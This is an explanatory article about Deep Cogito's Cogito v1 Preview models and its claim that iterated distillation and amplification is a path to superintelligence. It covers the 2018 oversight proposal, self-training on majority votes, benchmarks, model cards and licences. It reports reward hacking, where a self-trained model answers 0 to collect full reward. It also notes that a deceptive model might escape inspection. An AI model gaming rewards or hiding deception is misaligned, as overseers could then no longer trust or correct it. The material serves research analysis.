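# Deep Cogito's Cogito v1 Preview Models and Their Claim to a Path to Superintelligence

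## Before the release: the 2018 proposal and the founding of Deep Cogito

On 8 April 2025 Deep Cogito, a San Francisco startup, released five language models that anyone could download. Its announcement, *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), presented the training method behind them as "a path to general superintelligence", the company's term for AI that exceeds human ability across domains rather than in just one, such as Go. The company called the method iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a name AI safety researchers knew from a 2018 proposal for keeping AI training under human supervision. Deep Cogito likewise described its method as an alignment strategy, meaning a way of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it.

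### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "70B" model has 70 billion of them. Deep Cogito's five models had 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models are usually more capable and need more hardware to run. All five models had open weights, a term for parameters that anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

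Language models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text. This produces a base checkpoint, which can continue a passage fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The second stage, post-training, turns the base checkpoint into a usable assistant. Deep Cogito started with base checkpoints from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, so anything IDA contributed came during post-training.

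Distillation is a common technique in post-training. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito releases open-source language models that outperform Llama* (2025) describes its usual form, in which developers send prompts to a large model, save the answers and train a smaller, cheaper model on them. A model can also be trained on its own answers, produced with extra computation. Amplification is the general term for using more computation on a question, including by combining the results of several calls to the model. A reasoning mode is one form of amplification because the model writes out its thinking before it answers, while in standard mode it answers at once. Deep Cogito's models offered both modes, which makes them hybrid reasoning models.

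### The original proposal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the question of where a training signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Neither method works for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, because no single person can understand enough of the situation to judge a system's behaviour, and long-run results take years to appear. Developers then use a substitute they can measure, such as user satisfaction, but a system that maximises the substitute hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

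The 2018 paper, which uses the shorter name Iterated Amplification, lets a human expert H call on several copies of the model X that is in training. H and the copies together form a system that should do somewhat better than X alone, and X learns from that system's answers. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question and poses subquestions one after another. X answers each of them, and H composes a final answer from the subanswers. The system records every decision that H makes.
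2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with X answering the subquestions, works through many more questions. This yields a large stock of question-and-answer pairs at little cost in human time.
4. X trains on those pairs, so that it learns to give in one step the answer that the team reached in several.

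The first three processes do the amplifying and the fourth is the distillation.

A five-number version of one of the paper's tasks shows how the loop lets X learn to answer harder questions. Take a rule that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 to 1. To find where 1 ends up after four applications, H asks X where 1 lands after two, and X answers 4. H then asks where 4 lands after two, and X answers 5, which is the answer to the whole question. At the start of training, X answers at random, but H can answer a two-step question alone by looking up the rule twice, and X soon learns to copy those answers. Once X is reliable at two steps, H can use it to answer four-step questions. X then learns to answer those, and H can use it for eight steps. Christiano and colleagues ran this with 64 numbers and up to 63 applications of the rule.

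The 2018 proposal's example of a realistic task is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Each question splits into smaller ones about particular routes, groups of passengers, construction and maintenance. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much inconvenience to some passengers is acceptable to save money. H makes these judgments, and X is supposed to learn them along with how to forecast costs and ridership.

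The scheme counted as an alignment proposal because human judgment stays the source of the training signal, even for questions that no human could check as a whole. There is no outside score to maximise, and the only standard of a good answer is how H splits questions and weighs the replies. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers the theoretical limit. With unlimited data, model size and training time, X would imitate an immense tree of humans consulting one another, and the hope that it would be safe rests on people doing all the steering in that tree. Researchers still used the term in this sense when Deep Cogito launched. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), from the same month, lists iterated amplification among the methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

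### What the experiments tested

The evidence behind the proposal was narrow. Christiano and colleagues trained X on five toy problems: repeatedly applying a permutation, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over a wildcard pattern, finding the shortest path through a network of points, and finding the root of a tree. The problems were written as short strings of symbols, not in natural language. A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, played H and split up the questions.

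For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on the correct answers. Iterated Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. This supports the claim that learning how to break a problem up can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it from labelled answers. It also shows that training can stay stable while the model's target keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can break up the tasks that matter, and they left a convincing demonstration on real problems to future work.

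### Splitting tasks and passing on errors

The proposal requires that a human can coordinate several copies of X so that they outperform one copy. Christiano and colleagues argued that this requirement is modest. The collaboration need not be efficient, since a team of ten that does 10% better than one member still yields a signal to learn from. The copies can also work in sequence, and they don't have the rivalries of human coworkers. Hubinger doubted that the approach would work for problems solved by a flash of insight. If a tree of people working on small pieces cannot reproduce such insights, X will not learn them from the tree.

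The other difficulty is that errors accumulate. X is always a little less accurate than the team it imitates, and the team's answer to a harder question relies on several easier answers all being right. Suppose X gets 99% of two-step questions right and a four-step question depends on two of them. If mistakes are independent, the team gets about 98% of four-step questions right. Even if X then copied the team perfectly, accuracy would fall to 96% at eight steps, 92% at sixteen and 85% at thirty-two. In the toy tasks, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next, and the splitting algorithm could return a question mark when subanswers contradicted each other, a built-in check that is missing for a task like writing an essay on transport policy.

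Mistaken values can pass down the chain as well as mistaken facts. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, illustrates the difference with the game of Go, where an aligned but weak player tries to win and fails, while a capable but misaligned one brings about something other than a win. Each round of distillation would have to preserve the aim while raising the skill. Christiano and colleagues also noted that X stops using the human's way of splitting a problem once training is over and may solve it quite differently, so supervising the steps does not amount to supervising the finished model. Hubinger proposes that the human, assisted by the previous version of the model, inspect each new version for deception. He concedes that a deceptive model might still escape detection.

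### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

Game-playing research had already used the same two-step loop for purposes unrelated to human oversight. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The slow "expert" is a tree search, a program that plays out thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move. The fast "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead.

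After training on the search's moves, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search. When the researchers then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves, the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling the amount of search without the network won only 56%. The improved search then supplies better moves for training the next network.

Later that year, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that took the loop much further. It began with a randomly initialised network, which estimated good moves and the likely winner. A tree search guided by the network played games against itself, and the network then trained to match the search's choice of moves and the actual results. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), after 36 hours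 the program overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could defeat that version by 100 games to none. A longer run of 40 days, with a larger network, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without search, the network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, so distillation had transferred much of the search's strength to the network.

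Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their method resembles expert iteration, but said the key difference is that expert iteration has an external objective and theirs does not. In Go, the rules determine who won regardless of how the network evaluated the positions, so a network that misjudges them is corrected when it loses games. In original IDA, a human provides that correction. Removing the human therefore requires a substitute, such as a checkable answer or the model's own assessment of its work.

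### A second meaning of "IDA"

By early 2025 some writers were using the name IDA for the loop alone. Ord, at the University of Oxford, described it as a way to turn extra computation into a more capable language model. A developer would take a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, train a successor to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, and repeat. No human splits up the questions in this version. Ord called it a plausible route to rapid self-improvement but said it might not work. The gains might level off quickly, each round might need a larger network, or the method might succeed only in mathematics and programming. He treated the prospect mainly as a problem for governance, because a company could complete many rounds in private while outsiders did not know how capable its best model was.

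*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, appeared on 3 April 2025, five days before Deep Cogito's release, and uses the term IDA in the same way. In the chapter for March 2027, an invented company, OpenBrain, uses IDA to build a superhuman programmer. Amplification there means letting the model think longer, running many copies in parallel and keeping only the best results, and distillation means training a new model to reach those results faster and with less computation. The chapter cites AlphaGo as the precedent. It lists IDA among its "algorithmic breakthroughs", while the attempt to align the resulting system comes a month later in the story and relies on other techniques. The scenario does address how answers are to be judged. Early versions of IDA worked on mathematics and code because those have checkable answers, and the method spreads to other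 tasks only once models can judge more subjective work. *AI 2027* also says that self-improvement had already seen "minor successes" in general intelligence, and links that remark to the 2018 paper, with its five toy problems.

Definitions in the alignment literature had also begun to leave out the human. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, still classes IDA as an alignment approach and cites Christiano and colleagues, but defines it as weaker AIs teaching and amplifying smarter successors. A company that trained a model on the results of that model's own longer thinking, as Deep Cogito did, could meet this definition without any human overseer, but the original argument for safety would then no longer apply.

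### The founders and their first funding

Drishan Arora and Dhruv Malhotra, both formerly of Google, founded Deep Cogito. Arora was a senior software engineer at Google and, by his own account in VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, led the language modelling for its generative search product. Malhotra was a product manager at Google DeepMind. A company press release of August 2026 misspells his surname as "Malrana". South Park Commons, one of the company's first investors, spells it "Malhotra" in the founder profile in *Deep Cogito*, as does the company's LinkedIn page, according to TechCrunch's launch story, *Deep Cogito emerges from stealth with hybrid AI ‘reasoning’ models*.

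The two men joined the investor's fellowship for founders in March 2024 with an application for a search company. Agarwal (2026), in *Why We Backed Deep Cogito*, recalls Arora later saying that the real plan was to take openly available pre-trained models and align them better, bringing Llama 3 up to the level of GPT-4. New releases from Meta and Google overtook that plan within months, and Arora retrained on the newer models. Agarwal, whose firm has a stake in the company's success, also quotes Arora describing IDA as "AlphaZero applied to natural language". AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, played games in which the rules determined who won.

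Deep Cogito was founded in June 2024, according to California state filings. The venture capital firm Benchmark led its seed round, which closed that November, and Benchmark's Eric Vishria joined the board. VentureBeat reported the size of the round as $13 million.

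## April 2025: the argument for superintelligence, the training method and the benchmarks

Five months after closing its seed round, Deep Cogito stated its mission as "building general superintelligence". In its launch announcement, the company distinguished superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across domains. It wrote that better reasoning alone might bring AGI closer, but that superintelligence would require language models to get past the limits of whoever or whatever trains them.

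### The argument

The company's reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI systems that surpassed humans at games, beginning with AlphaGo, combined two ingredients. One was advanced reasoning, the ability to find much better solutions with more computation. The other was iterative self-improvement, which let them keep getting better without an overseer's abilities setting a strict limit.
2. Language models have made progress in reasoning, but their overseers still cap them. A small model inherits the limits of the larger model that supplies its training answers. The largest models learn mostly from data that humans have curated, so human intellect limits them.
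3. A training loop that alternates amplification and distillation removes the cap, because progress then depends mainly on computation and on how well the loop works.
4. The loop is therefore a path to general superintelligence.

Deep Cogito was more cautious in the body of the announcement than in its title. In the body, it called the method "an initial approach" that "may offer" a path to superintelligence.

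The first premise leaves out the rules of Go, which corrected AlphaGo Zero whenever its search favoured a losing move. Nothing comparable corrects a language model when it drafts an essay or gives legal advice.

The second premise overstates the cap. By April 2025 developers were already training models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek had built its R1 reasoning model largely this way. A program that runs code or compares final answers can reward a solution that no person or larger model could have written. A supervising model can also help train another model on problems harder than those it was trained on itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) cites an example from Sun and colleagues, who used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. A model learned to solve problems from the two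 hardest levels with the help of a grading model trained only on the three easiest.

### The training loop

In each round of IDA, Deep Cogito amplifies the model's answers and then distils them back into the same model. Deep Cogito described the amplification techniques only in a footnote, saying they were similar to writing out a chain of thought, verifying answers and sampling several responses. The next round starts with a model that should also give better answers when it thinks for longer.

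For example, the model might write five long answers to a question about a contract dispute, compare them and keep the best. Training would then make its immediate answer more like that one.

Many reasoning models of the time wrote very long chains of thought before answering. Deep Cogito deliberately kept its models' chains short because it thought that most users don't want to wait and that short chains are easier to distil back into the parameters. It also expected a model's thinking to become more powerful after IDA and so to need less text.

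Deep Cogito said a small team developed the models in about 75 days, with a fraction of the computation that developers usually use at this stage. It also said IDA takes less time and scales better than distillation from larger models or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. The company gave no measurements of time or computation for either alternative.

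In another footnote, Deep Cogito made its most ambitious claim, that it used the method for all domains, including those without the checkable answers of coding and mathematics. That would require some way of recognising a better answer about history or public policy, and the company did not explain how it selected answers in any domain. It also did not disclose the number of rounds, the training data or the amount of computation. (It first reported its combined training costs, under $3.5 million, in July, in Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025).) It did not compare a model trained with the loop to the same base checkpoint trained without it. Clay-Atlas (2025), a personal blog whose author was impressed by one of the models, called the method "somewhat briefly explained" and used the 2018 paper to describe the training process.

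The 2018 paper is a poor guide to the company's method. Original IDA centres on a human who splits up questions and combines the answers, but Deep Cogito mentioned no human in that role. Deep Cogito also treated the overseer as a limit to overcome, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted to extend what the overseer could do so that supervision could keep up with the model.

The company nevertheless kept the term "alignment strategy" and repeated it in *cogito v1 preview qwen 14B*, its page for one of the models. It may have been using "alignment" more loosely. Developers also speak of "aligning" a base checkpoint when they train it to be helpful and follow instructions, and Arora used the word in much the same sense in the early plan to align open models well enough to match GPT-4. In that sense, the label fits most post-training methods, and the original reasons for expecting a safe result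 do not carry over.

### Can a model learn from its own votes?

Whether the loop can improve a model without an outside check depends on how it selects the better answers. One simple way is to sample several responses and take a majority vote. The following arithmetic is an illustration, since Deep Cogito did not publish its procedure. Take a question with two possible answers, a vote over five independent samples, and perfect distillation, so that afterwards the model alone is right as often as the vote was. If each sample is right with probability p, the vote is right when at least three samples are:

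P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This is the five-vote case of a general formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For a model that is right 60% of the time, the three terms come to 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so its accuracy rises to about 68%. A second round takes it to 81% and a third to 95%. A model that is right 40% of the time falls to 32%, then 19%, then 5%. In both cases the samples increasingly agree with one another, so the developer cannot tell from agreement alone whether the model is getting better or worse.

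An average score can hide the difference. Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of answering correctly on seven questions in ten and a 40% chance on the rest. Its overall score climbs from 54% to 57% and then 63%, so the loop seems to be working. But the score can never pass 70%, because on the other three questions in ten the model grows surer of the wrong answer. The model's initial leanings, rather than the overseer, now limit its performance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on majority votes drives a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong.

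Answer verification, which Deep Cogito also listed, could do better. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and a checker approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the checker passes 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the new training examples are right. But a checker that tends to make the same errors as the model might approve half the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. It would then pass 20 right and 48 wrong, so only 29% would be right. For code, the checker can be a program that runs it. For most other work, the checker would have to be a person or a model, and the result would depend on how accurately it judges answers.

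A month after Deep Cogito's launch, Shafayat and colleagues tested self-training on mathematics, using reinforcement learning to reward each answer that matched the majority of the model's own samples. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and the majority votes became more accurate, which improved the labels for later steps. With longer training, performance collapsed suddenly. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement.

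*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of this in a small model trained on science questions. Asked about preparing a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution required 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Asked about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right expression but again answered 0, and both responses earned the full reward.

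Developers can delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could tell when to stop training by using true answers for just 1% of the problems. In their experiments, restricting training to the easiest third of the problems kept the model improving through three passes over the data. Training also stayed stable when a fixed earlier version of the model produced all the labels in advance. If Deep Cogito's existing model writes its answers before training begins, a single round of the company's loop may resemble this last arrangement, which would make it safer than continuous self-reward. Over many rounds, though, the labels would still come from a changing model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) offers another remedy, using answers to reworded versions of a question to help supply the labels. Voting accuracy held steady with this method but declined sharply with plain majority voting.

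The best argument for the company against the arithmetic above came in October 2026 from Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. That arithmetic treats every question separately, but a model has one set of parameters, and each training step adjusts them to fit many questions at once. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and labels for other questions account for the rest. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the right ones push it in a shared direction and add up.

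To see whether this corrects mistakes in practice, they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on its own majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in its training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would get right by chance. Of the problems the original model got right, the trained model got only 4.4% wrong. So a model can correct some of its initial majority answers without any outside check, which would be impossible under the 70% ceiling in the illustration.

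The same research also shows when this should fail. Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of correct labels at random, which left the direction of training intact. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, most of the agreement with the correct direction disappeared, and at 31%, training pointed away from it. A popular misconception, or a preference for long and confident answers, would likewise bias many labels in the same way. Such biases seem more likely in open-ended writing and advice, where Deep Cogito's claim about all domains matters most, than in mathematics.

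Even in mathematics, self-training improved accuracy less than training with true answers. On the full set of 500 test problems, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-training and to 84.5% with true answers. The training runs were short and used one model from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues' findings make Deep Cogito's loop more plausible, but they are not evidence that it works over many rounds or outside mathematics.

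### The benchmark results

Deep Cogito compared its models with open models of similar size. In standard mode, it compared them with Meta's and Alibaba's own instruction-following versions of Llama and Qwen. In reasoning mode, it used Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 Distill models, which are smaller models trained on the output of R1. The main results below come from VentureBeat and, for the 70B model's reasoning score on MMLU, from The Digital Insider's *Deep Cogito open LLMs use IDA to outperform same size models*. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

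| Cogito model and mode | Test | Cogito | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, standard | MMLU | 65.4% | Llama 3.2 3B: 58.7% |
| 8B, standard | MMLU | 80.5% | Llama 3.1 8B: 67.7% |
| 8B, reasoning | MATH | 60.2% | R1 Distill 8B: 80.6% |
| 70B, standard | MMLU | 91.7% | Llama 3.3 70B: 85.3% |
| 70B, reasoning | MMLU | 91.0% | R1 Distill 70B: 86.6% |
| 70B, reasoning | MATH | 83.3% | R1 Distill 70B: 89.0% |
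| 70B, standard | Aggregate score | 54.5% | Llama 4 Scout: 53.3% |

Meta's own MMLU figure for Llama 3.3 70B, listed in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, is 86.0%. Deep Cogito used a figure 0.7 points lower, a difference too small to explain its lead. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, its margins over Qwen2.5 were smaller, about two to three points on aggregate scores.

The aggregate score in the last row is almost certainly the global average on LiveBench, a general test whose organisers regularly replace its questions. Deep Cogito published a chart under that name, and AIM Research's *From Stealth To Superintelligence, Meet Deep Cogito* lists LiveBench among the tests on which the 70B model beat Llama 4 Scout. Cogito 70B led by 1.2 points. Scout has 109 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so Cogito 70B needed less storage but more computation to run.

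The MATH results fit poorly with the argument about overseers. DeepSeek made its R1 Distill models with the method that Deep Cogito says caps a model's intelligence, yet they beat the Cogito models by 20.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.7 points at 70 billion. Deep Cogito's decision to keep reasoning chains short may explain part of the gap. The starting model also matters. Cogito 32B, built on Qwen, scored 91.8% in reasoning mode, well above the larger Cogito 70B, built on Llama.

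The gap between a model's scores in the two modes also gives a rough idea of how much it could still learn from longer thinking. On MMLU, reasoning mode raised the 3B model from 65.4% to 72.6% and the 8B model from 80.5% to 83.1%. The 70B model did slightly worse with reasoning than without it, so it had little left to learn from reasoning mode on questions like these. Distillation may already have made its immediate answers as good as its reasoned ones, or longer thinking may never have helped a model of that size much on a test that relies heavily on knowledge. Scores from each round of training would help separate these explanations.

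Deep Cogito cautioned that benchmark scores "only loosely correlate" with how well a model serves its users. It also played down one of its largest leads, in tool calling, where a model writes a structured request to other software, such as a weather service. Cogito 8B scored above 89% on every type of tool call, against 35% to 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. The company attributed most of the improvement to Meta not having trained its models properly for that format, and said the gap shrank considerably when ordinary prompts asked for the same output.

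Deep Cogito removed test questions from its training data by string matching, which looks for identical text and can miss reworded or translated copies. Wilson and colleagues compared their 134 hard problems with about 29,000 training problems and found one exact copy and two more with heavily overlapping wording. Deep Cogito also could not clean the text that Meta and Alibaba had used to train the base checkpoints, although any test questions in that text would have helped the rival versions too.

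### What caused the higher scores?

Cogito's lead over other models of the same size shows that Deep Cogito's post-training was effective, at least on these tests, but not that repeated self-improvement was the reason. Cogito and its rivals also differed in their training questions, the skills their developers emphasised and the computation used. Tool calling is an example from the company itself, in which ordinary training in a neglected format produced a large lead. A single round of distillation could also have brought most of the gains.

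A direct test would train three copies of one base checkpoint on the same questions with the same amount of computation. One copy would train on ordinary answers, another on a single round of amplified answers, and the third on several rounds, with scores taken after each round. If the third copy improved steadily and the others could not match its gains, that would be evidence for the loop. AlphaGo Zero's developers could show its playing strength rising during training, but Deep Cogito published no such curve.

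To support its claim about escaping an overseer's limits, Deep Cogito pointed out that its 70B model outperformed Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which it described as distilled from models with 405 billion and 2 trillion parameters. By the company's own account, a distilled model is limited by its teacher's ability, so the claim needs a comparison with the two larger models. The announcement included no results against either.

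## What the model cards, licences and safety statements said

Deep Cogito published a model card for each of its five models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card describes a model's uses, training, evaluation and limits. The company used one template for all five and referred readers to the launch announcement for detailed evaluations.

### What the cards contain

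Each card opens with a short summary in which Deep Cogito describes the models as hybrid reasoning models trained in over 30 languages, and repeats that IDA is an alignment strategy for superintelligence. Charts of benchmark scores follow, then instructions for developers. The first code sample sets up a chatbot that talks like a pirate. To switch on reasoning mode, a developer changes one setting or adds the sentence "Enable deep thinking subroutine" to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Another sample demonstrates tool calling with a dummy weather function that always returns 22 degrees. The cards end with the licence and a contact address.

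In the model cards' only caveat, Deep Cogito suggests a repetition penalty, a setting that discourages a model from repeating itself, for the smallest model (3B) in reasoning mode. The cards omit several qualifications that the company made in its announcement, where it called the models "early checkpoints" and attributed most of their lead in tool calling to gaps in Meta's training. In the cards, it simply claims that they have "significantly higher" tool-calling ability than other models of the same size.

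*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card as a one- or two-page record to help people who had not built a model judge whether it suited their purpose. One of its examples was commercial face recognition, whose failures on darker-skinned women came to light only after companies had deployed it. The paper proposed nine sections, including one on unsuitable uses, modelled on warning labels for food and toys. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the card for the base checkpoint of Cogito 8B, covers most of the same topics. The table compares the two developers' cards with the proposal and combines three of the nine sections in one row.

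| Proposed section | Cogito v1 cards | Meta's Llama 3.1 card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Model type, name of the training method, licence, contact address | Also architecture, release date and training computation |
| Intended use | Coding, STEM, instruction following and general helpfulness; no excluded uses | Commercial and research use; excludes illegal uses, uses that Meta's policy bans and unsupported languages |
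| Factors that affect performance | None | Scores in seven languages other than English |
| Metrics, evaluation data and results | Charts against rival models | Tables with the metric for each test |
| Training data | None | About 15 trillion tokens of public data up to December 2023, plus fine-tuning data that includes over 25 million synthetic examples |
| Ethical considerations | None | Safety training, attempts by experts to provoke harmful output, and work on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks |
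| Caveats and recommendations | One setting for the 3B model | Warning about inaccurate, biased or objectionable output; advice to run further safety tests |

Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company might keep its training techniques private or be unable to describe its data in full, but they still asked for a minimal description. Deep Cogito gave a few details elsewhere. In July 2025 it mentioned the cost of "synthetic and human data generation" for its models, so people apparently contributed to some of the training data. It did not explain whether they wrote answers, judged them or did something else.

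The language claim shows why the missing sections matter to users. The cards do not name the 30 or more languages, so a developer who wanted to build a Swahili service on Cogito 8B could not learn from the card whether Deep Cogito had trained the model in Swahili. Meta supports eight languages in Llama 3.1 and strongly discourages developers from using the model for conversation in others without further training and safeguards. Even among those eight, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on MMLU in Spanish and only 50% in Thai.

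### Base checkpoints and licences

Deep Cogito described all five models as "released under an open license for commercial use", but their licences differ depending on the base checkpoint.

| Cogito model | Base checkpoint | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 Community License |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Apache 2.0 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Apache 2.0 |
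| 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 Community License (but see below) |

The 70B model card is inconsistent about its licence. In a mirrored copy, the header lists Llama 3.1 as the base model and gives the Llama 3.1 licence, but the bottom of the card names and links to the Llama 3.3 licence. The header is more likely to be right, because its licence matches the base model.

Only the 3B model derives from Llama 3.2, and Meta's licence does not cover the two Qwen-based models. VentureBeat incorrectly reported that the whole family derived from Llama 3.2 and came under Llama terms.

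Under any of these licences, a business can build a Cogito model into a paid product without paying a fee. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, has few conditions. The main ones are that anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark any files they changed. Meta's licences have more conditions.

A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the relevant Llama version was released. The release date was 23 July 2024 for Llama 3.1 and is given as 25 September 2024 in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). The clause counts users only in that earlier month, so a startup that launched an app on Cogito 8B in 2025 and later reached 800 million users would not trigger it. VentureBeat instead described the threshold as a ceiling that a growing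 product might reach, after which its owner would need a paid licence. The licence lets Meta decide at its discretion whether to grant permission and does not mention a price.

For most users, Meta's acceptable use policy matters more. The Llama 3.1 version bans uses such as writing malware, developing weapons, practising medicine or law without a licence, and operating critical infrastructure where people could get hurt. It also requires developers to tell end users about any known dangers of their system. These rules cover Cogito 8B, and the licence for the 3B model incorporates a similar policy. Cogito 14B is under Apache 2.0, which has no such policy, so a company that used it to help run a power station would not break the licence, though the same use of Cogito 8B could. Deep Cogito does not mention this difference in the cards.

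Meta also requires anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama to prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, blog post or other documentation. The phrase does not appear in the text of the Llama-based Cogito cards or in the launch announcement, although Deep Cogito thanks the Llama team and names the base checkpoints in the announcement. A notice on another related page would also satisfy the licence.

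Meta's licence requires the name of a model built from Llama to begin with "Llama", but Deep Cogito used names such as "cogito-v1-preview-llama-8B". "llama-cogito-v1-preview-8B" would have been acceptable. The company's version still shows where the model came from, so users lose little, but Meta has the right to terminate the licence for a breach of any term.

### Open weights and "open source"

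In the launch announcement, Deep Cogito promised that "all models will be open source". It released the models' weights but not the training data or the code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the IDA process. The licences of the three Llama-based models also forbid particular uses, which the usual definition of open-source software does not allow.

Because the weights are open, a researcher can download Cogito 8B and test how it responds to dangerous requests without asking the company. To find out whether repeated rounds of IDA caused those responses, the researcher would also need the intermediate versions of the model or the means to recreate them.

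By November 2025 Deep Cogito was using the narrower term "open-weight", which *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) applies to the new model. But a careers page from about the same time still described the company's goal as "open source general superintelligence". The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* (2026) lists no post-training data or training code for v2.1 either.

### What the company said about safety

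In its April 2025 announcement, Deep Cogito used "alignment" only as a label for its training method, IDA, which it called a "promising alignment technique for self-improvement". It did not discuss harmful requests, misuse or how people would keep control of a superintelligent system. Together AI, which hosts the models, describes one on its *Cogito V1 Preview Qwen 32B API* page as "trained with IDA for alignment", which makes alignment sound like a feature that customers can count on.

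Deep Cogito came closest to a safety statement on 31 July 2025, when it announced its next models. It planned to develop a training recipe for unbounded improvement and then scale it with more computation. It said each step would have to work beyond human-level intelligence, which required "techniques that can reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans". The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues addressed the same problem. Deep Cogito did not name a technique or explain how it would test one.

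The sentence is also ambiguous, since supervising a system can mean preventing it from doing harm or giving it a training signal good enough to keep improving it. The second meaning is more likely, because the company's next paragraph describes its main focus in v1 as a training signal not limited by the overseer's intelligence.

Deep Cogito's November 2025 post has no safety statement. The company's careers page advertised technical jobs working on superintelligence, with duties ranging from reinforcement learning to data pipelines and evaluation, but did not mention safety. Deep Cogito's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated May of that year, requires users of the company's chat service to be adults and allows the company to monitor for abuse. That monitoring does not cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

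None of these pages, including the three release posts, the careers page and the privacy policy, contains a safety policy or a list of banned uses. None gives a risk threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability at which the company would add safeguards or withhold a model.

### Starting from base checkpoints

Deep Cogito started from Meta's and Alibaba's base checkpoints, which had not been through the training that teaches the companies' chat models to refuse some dangerous requests. For the Llama 3.1 chat models, Meta combined examples from human contractors with synthetic data, including adversarial and borderline requests, and also tried to reduce refusals of harmless ones. Asking a base checkpoint how to make a bomb might produce instructions, a refusal or a list of similar questions.

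The finished Cogito models may still refuse many such requests. Deep Cogito could have added refusals to its training data, and any answers it used from another company's chat model could have included refusals too. The cards give no information on what, if anything, replaced Meta's and Alibaba's safety training.

The training loop could also strengthen or weaken a model's refusals, depending on how it selected answers. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 70% of its responses and the loop samples five responses each time. If the loop keeps the majority's choice, it trains the model on a refusal about 84% of the time. If a grader instead picks the response that looks most helpful, and ranks any real answer above a refusal, the loop trains on a refusal only when all five responses are refusals, which happens about 17% of the time. Deep Cogito said it had optimised for "general helpfulness",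 among other things, but did not publish its selection rule.

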